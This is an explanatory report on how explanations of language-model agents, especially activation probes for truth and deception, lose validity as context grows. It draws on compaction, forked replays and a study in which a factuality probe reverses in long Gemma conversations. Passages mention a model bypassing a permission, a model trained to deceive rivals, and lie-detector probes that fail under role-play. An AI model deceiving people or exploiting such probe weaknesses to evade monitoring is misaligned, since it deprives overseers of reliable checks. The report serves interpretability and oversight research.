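# How long an explanation of an AI agent's behavior stays valid during a long task

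## What it means for an explanation of an agent to stay valid

A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools in a loop. At each step, it chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reads the result. Developers give agents tasks that take hundreds of steps, and they want explanations of the agents' behavior because knowing why an agent left one file alone helps them guess what it will do with the next. Most methods explain behavior at a single moment. But the agent's situation at step 200 may be very different from its situation at step 10, so an explanation that was true at step 10 may no longer be true.

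### The loop, and what changes inside it

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that receives a high-level goal from a person, splits it into sub-tasks on its own, acts by calling tools or other agents, updates its plan when it sees the results, and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. People check on the agent far less often than it acts, so whoever is responsible for it has to rely on some description of it.

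*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's loop in symbols. At step t, the software turns the latest observation into text tokens xₜ. These update the history to hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), and the agent then takes the action aₜ = π(hₜ, xₜ), where π is the policy, the rule that leads from a history to an action. In practice, the model gives each possible continuation a probability and the software draws one. The policy comes from the model's weights, which are numbers set by training that don't change during the task. Anything that differs between step 10 and step 200 is in the history, the latest observation or the outside world.

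In this report, a step is one action and the observation that follows it. An episode is a full run, from the first instruction to the last action. The context is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action.

Tool results, such as file listings, error messages and pages of documentation, make the context grow. Agents may also keep a memory, usually notes that they write to files and read back later. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so long episodes need compaction, which replaces older context with something shorter. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes the common form, in which the model summarizes the older turns while the most recent ones can stay word for word.

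UK AISI's *Compaction*, a manual page for the AI Security Institute's Inspect testing software, lists several cruder forms of compaction. By default, Inspect compacts when the context reaches 90% of the window. One setting has a model summarize the history. Another deletes old reasoning and then old tool results, sparing only the last three tool uses. A third drops the oldest messages and keeps, for example, 80% of the conversation. All of these shrink only the model's input and leave the full history in the log. That is convenient for auditors, but a person who reads the log at step 200 can see a reason that is no longer in the agent's context. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a method in which people can't read even the replacement for the history, because the item that carries the agent's state forward is encrypted and "not intended to be human-interpretable".

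Each compaction also affects later ones. *StateComp* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding when to compress, calls what remains after each replacement the "effective history." The next action and the next decision about what to compress both depend on it.

### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix its booking software, which shows the wrong times to customers abroad. At step 7 the agent opens a notes file and finds the line "billing depends on parser.py, do not edit". At step 10 it leaves parser.py alone and starts a new file to correct the times afterwards. An observer could explain this choice in four ways.

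An attribution credits the action to particular parts of the context, here the line about billing. It implies that without the line the agent would probably have edited the parser. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) contrasts this with earlier work on "failure attribution", which searches for the place where a run went wrong. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) says the question for an agent is why it took this action now, given the alternatives and everything it had seen so far.

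A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. For example, a probe for "the agent regards this file as off limits" might give a high score at step 10.

The stated rationale is the reason the agent itself writes, such as "I will leave the parser alone because billing relies on it." Such statements can sound sincere and still be wrong, since the text doesn't have to match what caused the action.

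A goal ascription explains the choice by what the agent is trying to do, such as avoid breaking other teams' code. Such an explanation covers far more future behavior than a remark about one line in one file, so it is more useful if true but has many more chances to fail.

By step 200, the agent has read dozens of files and compaction has run at least once. At that step, it opens parser.py and edits it. Were the four explanations wrong all along?

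### Accounts of the past and standing descriptions

Whether an explanation of an agent's behavior stays valid depends on how it is used. An explanation of why the agent made a choice at step 10 stays valid, because if a line about billing caused that choice, this will still be true at step 200. But if an observer uses the same explanation to predict what the agent will do later, it can go out of date.

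*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps someone understand a thing in a given context, which includes time. It also distinguishes the context of the thing being explained from the context in which the explanation is given. In the paper's example, a man fails to get coffee from a smart machine and later receives a message on his phone about what happened. Because the message is about the earlier moment, he runs a risk only if he uses it to decide how to order tomorrow.

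It is easy to miss when an explanation of what an AI system did is also being used as a claim about what it would do in other situations. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) discusses claims of the kind that Anthropic's safety reports make, such as that a model viewed its bypass of a permission as legitimate. This claim describes a past event, but it reassures the reader only by suggesting that the model would not have bypassed the permission if it had viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a claim about other situations.

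An explanation is faithful if it was correct when it was made, and it stays valid for as long as it remains correct. An explanation that was faithful at step 10 can be useless by step 200. But an old explanation may also predict badly because it was never faithful, so the first thing to check is whether it ever predicted well.

Researchers have good tests for the first question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and collected each answer with its explanation. Other models then predicted the answer to a similar question, one that differed in at most two features, with and without the explanation. Their score is

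NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

or the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Across 7,000 question pairs it came to between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. So the models' own explanations carry real information, though far from all of it. Between 5% and 15% of them misled every predictor. GPT-5.2, for example, let four men die in a moral dilemma on the principle of not taking active measures, and then swerved when the sexes were swapped.

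Karvonen and colleagues apply the same idea to odd behaviors that turn up in ordinary transcripts. An investigating agent edits the prompt, samples the model 30 times and records whether the behavior changes. A predictor then has to guess the result. Predictors that could also consult tools for reading the model's activations did no better than predictors that had only the transcript. That is a discouraging baseline: before asking how long a reading from activations lasts, one has to show that it adds something on the first day. (The behaviors were mostly simple, such as coding slips, and the authors allow that the tools may do better on more sophisticated ones.)

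### Retained validity and the validity horizon

Both tests stay near the moment of explanation and change only a detail or two. For a long episode the same question has to be put at a distance. Let A_old be the accuracy with which an observer predicts the agent's later behavior from the old explanation, A_fresh the accuracy from an explanation of the same kind made at the later point, and C the accuracy of chance. Then

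retained validity = (A_old − C) / (A_fresh − C).

A retained validity of 1 means that the old explanation predicts the agent's behavior as well as a new one would, and 0 means that it no longer helps predict it at all. The validity horizon is the number of steps after which retained validity falls below a level that the user chooses. Both terms are defined for this report and are not established. The closest published measure is Mayne and colleagues' score, but its upper end is perfect prediction. Retained validity instead uses how well a new explanation predicts, so an old explanation doesn't score lower just because the agent has become harder to predict.

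In a hypothetical example, an observer predicts at several points whether the booking agent will next edit existing code or work around it. The two options come up equally often, so chance accuracy is 0.50.

| Step | A_old | A_fresh | Retained validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.85 | −0.14 |

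The horizon lies between 90 and 140 steps after the explanation was made if the required level is 0.5, and between 40 and 90 steps if it is 0.8. The negative value at the end is correct, because an explanation can become worse than none if the agent now tends to do the opposite of what it implies.

The ratio is meaningless when even a fresh explanation barely beats chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. In that case there is no validity to retain, and reporting a number would be misleading.

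Testing whether an explanation is still valid also requires measuring the noise floor, which is how much the agent's behavior varies across repeated runs from the same point. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software repairs. Over ten runs with nothing changed between them, the share of tasks that an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the most probable token, did not remove the variation, because the hardware and software that run the model are not perfectly repeatable. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The agent then looked in different places in the two runs and fixed the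 bug in only one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists causes outside the model, including tool errors and delays in the environment.

So a single run in which the agent departs from an explanation is weak evidence against it. A forked replay gives better evidence by saving the episode at some point and restarting it many times from there. If the booking agent is restarted 20 times from step 200 and edits the parser in 12 of those runs, a forecast that makes the same prediction every time can be right at most 60% of the time. An old explanation that scores 0.60 is then still as accurate as such a forecast can be. But the standard error on 20 runs is about 0.11, which is larger than the 0.10 gap between 0.60 and chance, so 20 runs would be too few. Bjarnason and colleagues also left compaction out of their study, so their figures may understate the noise in episodes long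 enough to need it.

### Three ways for an explanation to lapse

An explanation lapses when it stops describing the agent. A falling score shows that a lapse has happened, but several quite different events could have caused it.

An explanation may stop being valid because the agent has revised its view on new evidence. At step 130, the booking agent discovers that billing moved to another parser last year, so the warning in the notes is obsolete and editing the file is now sensible. The old rationale no longer applies, which is a good outcome. The account of the agent's goal may well still hold, since the agent is still taking care not to break other teams' code.

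The meaning of a measurement may also change while the agent stays the same. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for factuality whose readings reversed for claims about the conversation's topic. An observer who trusts such a probe will report that the agent changed its mind, when the change may be in what the score measures.

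The remaining possibility is that the text giving the reason is no longer in the agent's context. Compaction drops the line about billing, and the agent edits the parser because its context no longer contains a reason not to. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a real coding agent that settled on a solution and then took another route after compaction. The paper borrows from the philosophy of action the idea that an intention is a commitment one does not reopen without reason. This idea distinguishes two agents that look the same from outside because both edit the parser at step 200, although one had a reason to reconsider and the other had only lost its reason not to. The paper also points out that a summary, by rewording the agent's position, can change what seems settled even when the facts survive.

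*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a task may fail after compaction without compaction having contributed to the failure. Blaming compaction is justified only if a different version of the same history could plausibly have changed the agent's decision.

### Context, not age

The weights stayed the same in each of these cases, which suggests that explanations lapse because the agent's context changes, not because time passes. An explanation of an agent is a claim about its policy, namely that in contexts of a certain sort, a particular feature leads to a particular action. If the policy is fixed and the claim is true, it stays true, but it stops applying when the agent leaves contexts of that sort and could in principle apply again if the agent returns to them. Lampinen and colleagues similarly treat the growing conversation as a shift in the model's input, one that changes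 which interpretation of its activations counts as faithful.

If this is right, a change of context should be able to break an explanation even when no time passes. Aghzal and colleagues found such a case in a web agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that sometimes tries to use buttons or search boxes that the page does not have. They trained a probe to predict these errors before the agent wrote anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, the probe ranked the pair correctly about 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along the direction that a probe had learned corrected up to 85% of the errors but also spoiled 7% of valid actions. When they changed the prompt's list of available actions from JSON, a data format, to a numbered list, the probes became much less accurate and the corrections lost much of their effect, even though the task and the weights were the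 same.

Their experiments also show that an explanation can hold for some of an agent's steps but not others. When the researchers scrambled the list of available actions, the agent's choice changed only where the list was its sole source. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value earlier in the episode and recovered it from its own action history. The explanation "it read the list" can therefore be true on a first visit and false on a later one, because the history has grown. The experiments compare groups of steps and do not follow single episodes over time, so they illustrate the mechanism without giving a rate.

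Nobody knows in advance where the range of an explanation ends, so a step count may still be the best practical warning that the agent is near its limit. The environment can also change on its own, and then a description of outcomes ("it fixes what it touches") may fail even in a familiar context. Averages over many episodes can also mislead. Suppose that in every episode an explanation works perfectly until compaction, which happens anywhere between step 60 and step 180, and not at all afterwards. Average retained validity would decline gradually, as if it had a half-life, although the explanation failed abruptly in every episode. A validity horizon measured on one kind of task with one compaction method may not apply to other tasks or methods.

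### Calls to explain whole trajectories

Over the past year, several papers have argued that a single output is the wrong thing to explain. Chaduvula and colleagues propose explaining the trajectory instead, which is the full sequence of states, actions and observations. They found that standard attribution methods ranked the important features consistently in an ordinary classification task. On agent benchmarks, the same methods could show which broad traits were associated with success, but could not reliably show which rule a particular failed run had broken. A language model that judged complete logs against a checklist was better at identifying the broken rule. By its judgments, losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones.

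In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that a correct explanation of an agent's last step can miss the cause of a failure, because the original error may have happened several steps earlier. For example, a misreading at step t may narrow the agent's reasoning at t+2, affect its choice of tool at t+4 and lead to a visible failure only at t+7. They add that existing tools do not show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that methods built for isolated prompts cannot identify when in a run the model's reasoning began to drift.

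Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, trace the problem to three assumptions behind most work on the internals of models: that a few components account for a behavior, that there is a stable baseline to compare against, and that everything relevant happens inside the model. They answer the objection that testing behavior is enough by arguing that tests reveal that agents fail, and when, but not why, and may miss rare failures. This seems fair, though the negative result of Karvonen and colleagues shows that looking inside a model does not automatically help. The position paper's case study allowed at most ten interactions per task, so it is evidence that the assumptions fail early but cannot show what happens over hundreds of steps.

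The proposed remedies serve different uses. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) builds explanations from logs after a run, which suits explaining past actions. *Position: Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI*, a 2026 conference paper, recommends light monitoring throughout deployment, with deeper analysis when something goes wrong. In their study of the web agent, Aghzal and colleagues call for methods that track a model's beliefs from step to step and find when, if ever, open exploration turns into a fixed plan.

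## A factuality probe that reverses during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a probe that picks out true statements at the start of a conversation with Gemma 3 27B, an open model, can fail within a few turns, even though the model's weights don't change. They studied conversations rather than working agents, but the result is relevant to long agent tasks because they followed one probe as the context grew.

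### Building the probe

The researchers first needed questions with known answers. A language model wrote yes/no questions about basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and about the model itself, such as "Are you a large language model?". It then rewrote each question so that the opposite answer became correct. Otherwise, a probe could score well just by detecting the word "Yes". The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand.

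The researchers gave Gemma every question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer word. Because they supplied the answers, they could see how the model represents a wrong answer it would never have given.

The probe is a logistic regression that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score counts as "factual". The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. The researchers trained the probe on 90% of the general questions and tested it on the rest.

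To summarize how well the probe separates right from wrong answers over a whole set of questions, they used a margin score:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the nonfactual one. The margin is positive if factual answers score higher overall, near zero if the probe doesn't separate the two, and negative if the scores have reversed.

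The following example uses invented scores for two questions about chakras (centers of spiritual energy in some Indian traditions) before and after a conversation about chakras.

| Question (factual answer) | Before: factual, other | Difference | After: factual, other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do chakras show up on X-rays? (No) | 2.0, −1.5 | 3.5 | −1.0, 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Is chakra healing unproven? (Yes) | 1.0, −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1.0 |
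| Margin | | 5.0 | | −1.5 |

The margin ends up negative even though the probe still ranks the answers to one question correctly, so a negative margin doesn't mean that every question has flipped. The margin also doesn't change when the scores of both answers shift equally. If every score in the "before" column fell by 3, the margin would still be 5.0, but an alarm triggered by scores below zero would go off for every answer, true or false. One of the real conversations reversed the order of the answers' scores and also pushed all of the scores somewhat toward "not factual".

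### Opposite day

The first test was a short script in which a user says that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply follows this instruction by denying that it is opposite day. The script then gives two example answers from the model, that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

After the announcement, the probe was much worse at separating factual from non-factual answers, and after the examples it ranked non-factual answers above factual ones. An ethics probe built the same way also reversed.

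Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe may have learned to detect the answer that the context calls for, not the factual answer. This seems more plausible than three exchanges having convinced Gemma that the Earth is larger than the sun. Developers train models to answer factually, so the two answers are the same in ordinary contexts. If a probe was trained only in those contexts, nobody would notice which one it detected until the two differed. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that a measurement may not capture the thing it is named after.

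So the researchers trained a more robust probe by adding opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, still labeled by what is true. A probe that only detected the answer the prompt called for would get these examples wrong, so the regression had to find a direction that tracks the truth with and without the opposite-day script. To give the probe a good chance of working, they also chose the layer where it did best on general questions, including ones asked inside the conversations they were about to study.

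### Two conversations

In one of the two main conversations, a published transcript, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a role-play, the model explains the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation. The researchers replaced the original model's name with Gemma's, presented the text as Gemma's own history, and asked their questions at several points in each.

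The margin stayed roughly the same on general questions, but in both cases it fell below zero on questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's own answers changed similarly. The table shows the percentage of questions Gemma answered correctly.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness talk | After chakra talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
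| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

After the chakra conversation, Gemma answered every question about chakras wrongly but still got 95% of the general factual questions right. Its answers about its own identity were also less accurate, plausibly because the conversation ends with the model in the role of a god.

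An auditor who re-tested the probe on general facts at the end of the conversation would have concluded that it still worked. They would have missed the reversal, which affected only questions about the subject under discussion, usually the subject an auditor cares about. A single probe can therefore have several validity horizons at once. Here, the horizon was a few turns for questions about that subject and longer than the whole conversation for general questions. For the agent that was fixing booking software, a probe for "this file is off limits" might still work on files the agent has never dealt with but fail on parser.py.

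The consciousness questions are weaker evidence than the chakra questions because the researchers had to treat it as a fact that Gemma has no subjective experience, which some philosophers would dispute. They included the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

The reversal was present as soon as factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the model, and it persisted through the later layers. Choosing another layer for the probe would therefore not have avoided it.

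### What moves the reading

The readings also reversed in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side with small adjustments. This matters because replaying a script the model didn't write might be an unfair test.

A third script had two copies of a language model argue about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the probe's reading began to alternate, favoring whichever side was speaking, which is inconsistent with a lasting change of mind.

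The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. In it, the user says that Gemma has been under evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic, and Gemma criticizes its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions then recovered much of the way but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions got worse, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Neither effect could be predicted by a rule that a probe expires after a fixed number of turns.

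The probe's readings changed far less when the model's turn contained fiction than they did in the conversations. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed them, and a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed them somewhat more. The content of the text therefore can't fully explain the changes. Whether the model's own turns assert the claims or only narrate them seems to matter, but the stories also lacked the back-and-forth of a conversation, which may matter too.

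The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a weaker form of the same reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Larger models may adapt more to their context, or the smallest one may follow long conversations badly. Qwen3 14B, from a different developer, reproduced the opposite-day result. The consciousness conversation could not be used to test Qwen3 14B because, even in an empty context, the model got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right, about as many as by guessing.

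The researchers also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels by looking for one that responds consistently to "Yes" and "No" answers. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly. After a long conversation, these directions often performed at or below chance on questions about the conversation's topic, and many failed even on general facts. So the problem doesn't come from how the researchers labeled their training data.

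### Steering with opposite effects

Researchers also use such directions to control a model by pushing its activations along them, which is called steering. Aghzal and colleagues did this with their web agent.

The original probe reads the answer after it is in the context, which is too late to influence what the model answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore found a second direction, at the position just before the answer, that predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes". In an empty context, shifting Gemma's activations along this direction made it answer "Yes" more often to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same shift made it answer "No" more often.

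On the consciousness questions, however, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation. An engineer who had tested the intervention only on those questions would have thought it safe for long contexts. The experiment used a different direction at a different position, so it doesn't prove that the reversed factuality readings caused Gemma's wrong answers. It does show that an intervention can have the opposite of its intended effect, in addition to the problem of misleading readings.

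### Did the model change its mind?

Taken at face value, the probe's output means that Gemma came to believe in chakras. Context can change something in a model that deserves to be called a belief. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Llama 3.2 read long series of numbers drawn from a random source and used them as evidence about that source. After about 100 numbers, its predictions had converged toward the source's true distribution. When the source switched, both its predictions and its activations moved to match the new one.

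The chakra conversation contains only assertions about chakras, not evidence. That alone doesn't rule out a change of belief, since people also come to believe things they have only heard repeated. The alternating readings in the two-sided argument are harder to reconcile with a change of belief. Some of the disagreement is about what "belief" means. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief by what a model says and does, and in that sense Gemma's beliefs about chakras clearly changed.

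Which interpretation is right matters because they lead to different predictions. If Gemma's beliefs had changed, the new answers should persist when the speaker or tone changes. If it was playing a role, the answers should revert when the role ends. And if the probe had never measured factuality, an observer couldn't rely on its reading to detect either a change of belief or a role.

### Did the probe ever measure factuality?

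Even when a probe passes every test its makers set, it may still be unclear what the probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a small game. The prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. In ally rounds, the true bit is always the same as the answer the model should give, so a probe trained only on those rounds could learn to track either one. The two always differ in rival rounds.

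Jayabahu scores the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe scores 1, a useless one 0.5 and a completely reversed one 0. On rival rounds, the true bit and the called-for answer are opposites, so an ally-trained probe that scores a for the true bit scores 1 − a for the called-for answer. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained by reward to deceive rivals, an ally-trained probe scored 0.006 for the true bit at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of round scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the truth, although the first score alone could suggest that the model had learned to hide it.

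The game is very simple, and its prompt states the bit outright, so the successful probe may only have found a stored copy of the prompt. That probe also had about twice as much training data, including labeled rival rounds. But Jayabahu's argument about the labels doesn't depend on these details, and it explains the first opposite-day result well.

This explanation fits the sturdier probe less well, because that probe reversed despite having training data from both kinds of context. A probe trained to distinguish truth from one similar property may still confuse it with others. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for such confusions in eight published probes for truth, lying or deception. They had models answer questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and 13 other characters who reject established facts. They then placed the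 character's false answer and the ordinary assistant's true answer after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by reacting to the prompt alone.

Several probes' scores fell sharply when both answers followed the character prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901, when each answer followed its own prompt, to 0.328. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test, and the exception already tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. To a considerable extent, the probes had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions.

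von Klinski and colleagues also trained a probe of their own, with a remedy much like the opposite-day data: some training examples order the model to give false answers, while the labels still follow the truth. It scored 0.976 in the character test on Llama and stayed at or above 0.900 on all three models they tried. One of these was Gemma 3 27B, the model whose probe reversed in the chakra conversation.

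A long conversation may do something to a model that a character prompt doesn't, or Lampinen and colleagues may just have had a weaker probe. The two probes also read different positions in the text, and the character tests involve a single question and answer. Running the newer probe on the chakra conversation would help settle this, but neither paper includes such a test. There is also reason for caution about the newer probe, because some look-alikes remain unidentified. On Gemma 4 31B, an older probe did almost perfectly on all three of the study's tests for known look-alikes but scored 0.171 in the character test.

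A probe can fail even without a role or a conversation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes classified new statements of the same form almost perfectly. But up to layer 10, the same probes ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, classifying "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. They had picked up something about affirmative wording, and only probes from the middle layers onward worked on both forms. High accuracy on held-out examples is therefore weak evidence that a probe measures what it is meant to measure if those examples resemble the training data.

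### Did the model take on a role?

Lampinen and colleagues lean toward the view that the probe's readings depend on the role the model is playing. On this account, a language model continues a text as the character speaking would, and its activations represent what is true for that character. This explains why a replayed script has as much effect as a live conversation, why the reading alternates in an argument, and why a story has little effect, since the model is only the narrator.

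In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure the role a model is playing. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer questions as 275 different characters and in their ordinary manner as a helpful assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and for the assistant, then subtracted the average of the characters from the assistant average. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it shows how close the model is to its default persona.

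Moving a model along the axis changes what it claims about itself. When the researchers told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. After they moved it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience.

They then measured how the position changes during a conversation. Another model played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, particularly when the user pressed them to reflect on their own nature. The factuality probe reversed in this kind of conversation.

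The user's latest message was a good predictor of where the next reply would fall on the axis. It accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, depending on the model, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This is roughly what one would expect if each message largely sets the position anew. It fits the quick alternation in the two-sided argument and the partial recovery after a single critical exchange. (A user's latest message also reflects everything said before it, so the earlier conversation still matters.)

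This support for the role account is indirect, because Lu and colleagues did not measure factuality and the DeepMind team did not measure position on the axis. A direct test looks feasible, because Lu and colleagues developed a way to keep activations within the normal range along the axis. The method cut harmful responses to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without reducing the models' performance on benchmarks. If it also kept the margin positive during the chakra conversation, the case for the role account would be much stronger.

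Other evidence counts against a simple version of the account. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to be historical figures such as Darwin, and the model took on the identity every time they checked. They then applied a truth probe to claims that were respectable at the time but are false today, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light. The character's false beliefs scored closer to true than other falsehoods on similar topics, but the probe still mostly classified them as false, even while the model was speaking as the character.

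In that study, training Llama on in-character answers raised the probe's score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. The probe could detect larger changes. Training on bad medical advice, which makes models broadly malicious, moved the score for false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28.

So a model can take on a role without its truth readings reversing. Sturgeon and colleagues set the role with a single prompt, whereas the chakra conversation builds it up through the model's own assertions over successive turns, which may explain the different results. They also took most of their probe readings on claims in the user's message rather than in the model's reply, though they report that the placement made little difference. Nobody yet has a rule for which roles reverse a probe.

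The role account and the bad-probe account may both be right. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness and the effectiveness of probes both vary with the persona a model has adopted. If factuality works the same way, the change of role breaks the probe. This seems the most likely reading of the Gemma results, but it is an inference from several models and kinds of probe.

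### A candidate mechanism

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) followed up on the DeepMind result by examining what happens inside the model between layers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements, with instructions either to be honest or to lie. For each instruction, they computed the vector at each layer from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones.

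The honest and lying lines were almost parallel in the earlier layers where the two kinds of statement first separated. They diverged from around layer 9 and pointed in nearly opposite directions by the later layers. The same happened when the model was instructed to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and in a task without deception, where it had to say what was on the left from another person's viewpoint. The model seems to retrieve a fact first and then convert it into the answer the situation calls for.

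A few attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, seem to be involved. When Yang and colleagues copied the activity of these heads from runs where the model lied to runs where it was honest, its answers shifted toward lies and the lines rotated. Copying activity from the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the behavior and the rotation have a common cause, but do not claim that one causes the other.

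In the bit-reporting game, the ally-trained probes that ended up reversed had scored 1.000 at earlier layers. If the same process explained the reversal in long conversations, probes on earlier layers should keep the correct sign there too. In the DeepMind conversations, however, the reversal was present from the earliest layer where factuality could be read. Perhaps a long conversation changes which "fact" the model retrieves, whereas an instruction to lie only changes what the model does with the fact afterwards. This is only a plausible guess, because the models and reading positions also differ.

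### How far the result reaches

The DeepMind study covers only a handful of conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions, and the researchers deliberately chose dramatic ones. They tracked factuality in all of them but tested ethics only in the opposite-day conversation. They acknowledge that asking a question may change the role the model is playing, and that they have not established how the changes they observed happen.

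None of these conversations involved a task, a tool or compaction. Lu and colleagues found only slight drift in coding conversations, which is mildly reassuring for coding agents, but 15 turns with a simulated user are very different from 200 steps of file listings and error messages. Probes can also fail without the agent adopting a mystical persona. The sturdier probe passed its checks on general questions in every context tested, but still failed on the topic of the conversation. Whether ordinary work produces similar failures needs to be tested, and the answer matters to anyone who wants to use probes as alarms.

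### Feature dictionaries

The reversal also raises doubts about sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools for finding out what a model represents. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label a feature, for example as "legal language" or "error in code", by looking at the texts in which it is active, and they usually assume the label holds wherever the feature appears.

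Lampinen and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder's features are directions in activation space, like their probe, though they did not train a sparse autoencoder themselves. If a feature labeled "true statement" behaved as the probe did, its label would be wrong by the end of the chakra conversation, and nothing in the autoencoder's dictionary would show the error.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found a related weakness in the way sparse autoencoders learn. Let xₜ be the activation at token t, D the dictionary and zₜ the list of feature strengths. Training looks for a D and a zₜ that make the reconstruction Dzₜ close to xₜ, and adds a penalty λR(zₜ) for using many features. The total penalty is a sum over tokens. In Bayesian terms, minimizing a sum of penalties amounts to assuming a prior probability that is a product:

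P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ ∏ₜ exp(−λR(zₜ))

A product of this kind describes independent events, so the method assumes that the features at one token carry no information about the features at the next, and that every token needs about the same number of features.

Real activations violate both assumptions. In the models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the current activation, and the number of dimensions needed to describe an activation grew steadily over the text. This problem and the one about labels both come from treating each moment of a text in isolation, but they are distinct, since a feature could be highly predictable from context and still keep its meaning.

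Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits every activation into a predictable part and a new part. The predictable part is whatever the method can reconstruct from earlier activations, using an attention mechanism that learns which ones to draw on. An ordinary sparse autoencoder then describes the rest. The penalty applies only to the new part, so the context that carries over from one token to the next no longer has to fit into a few independent features.

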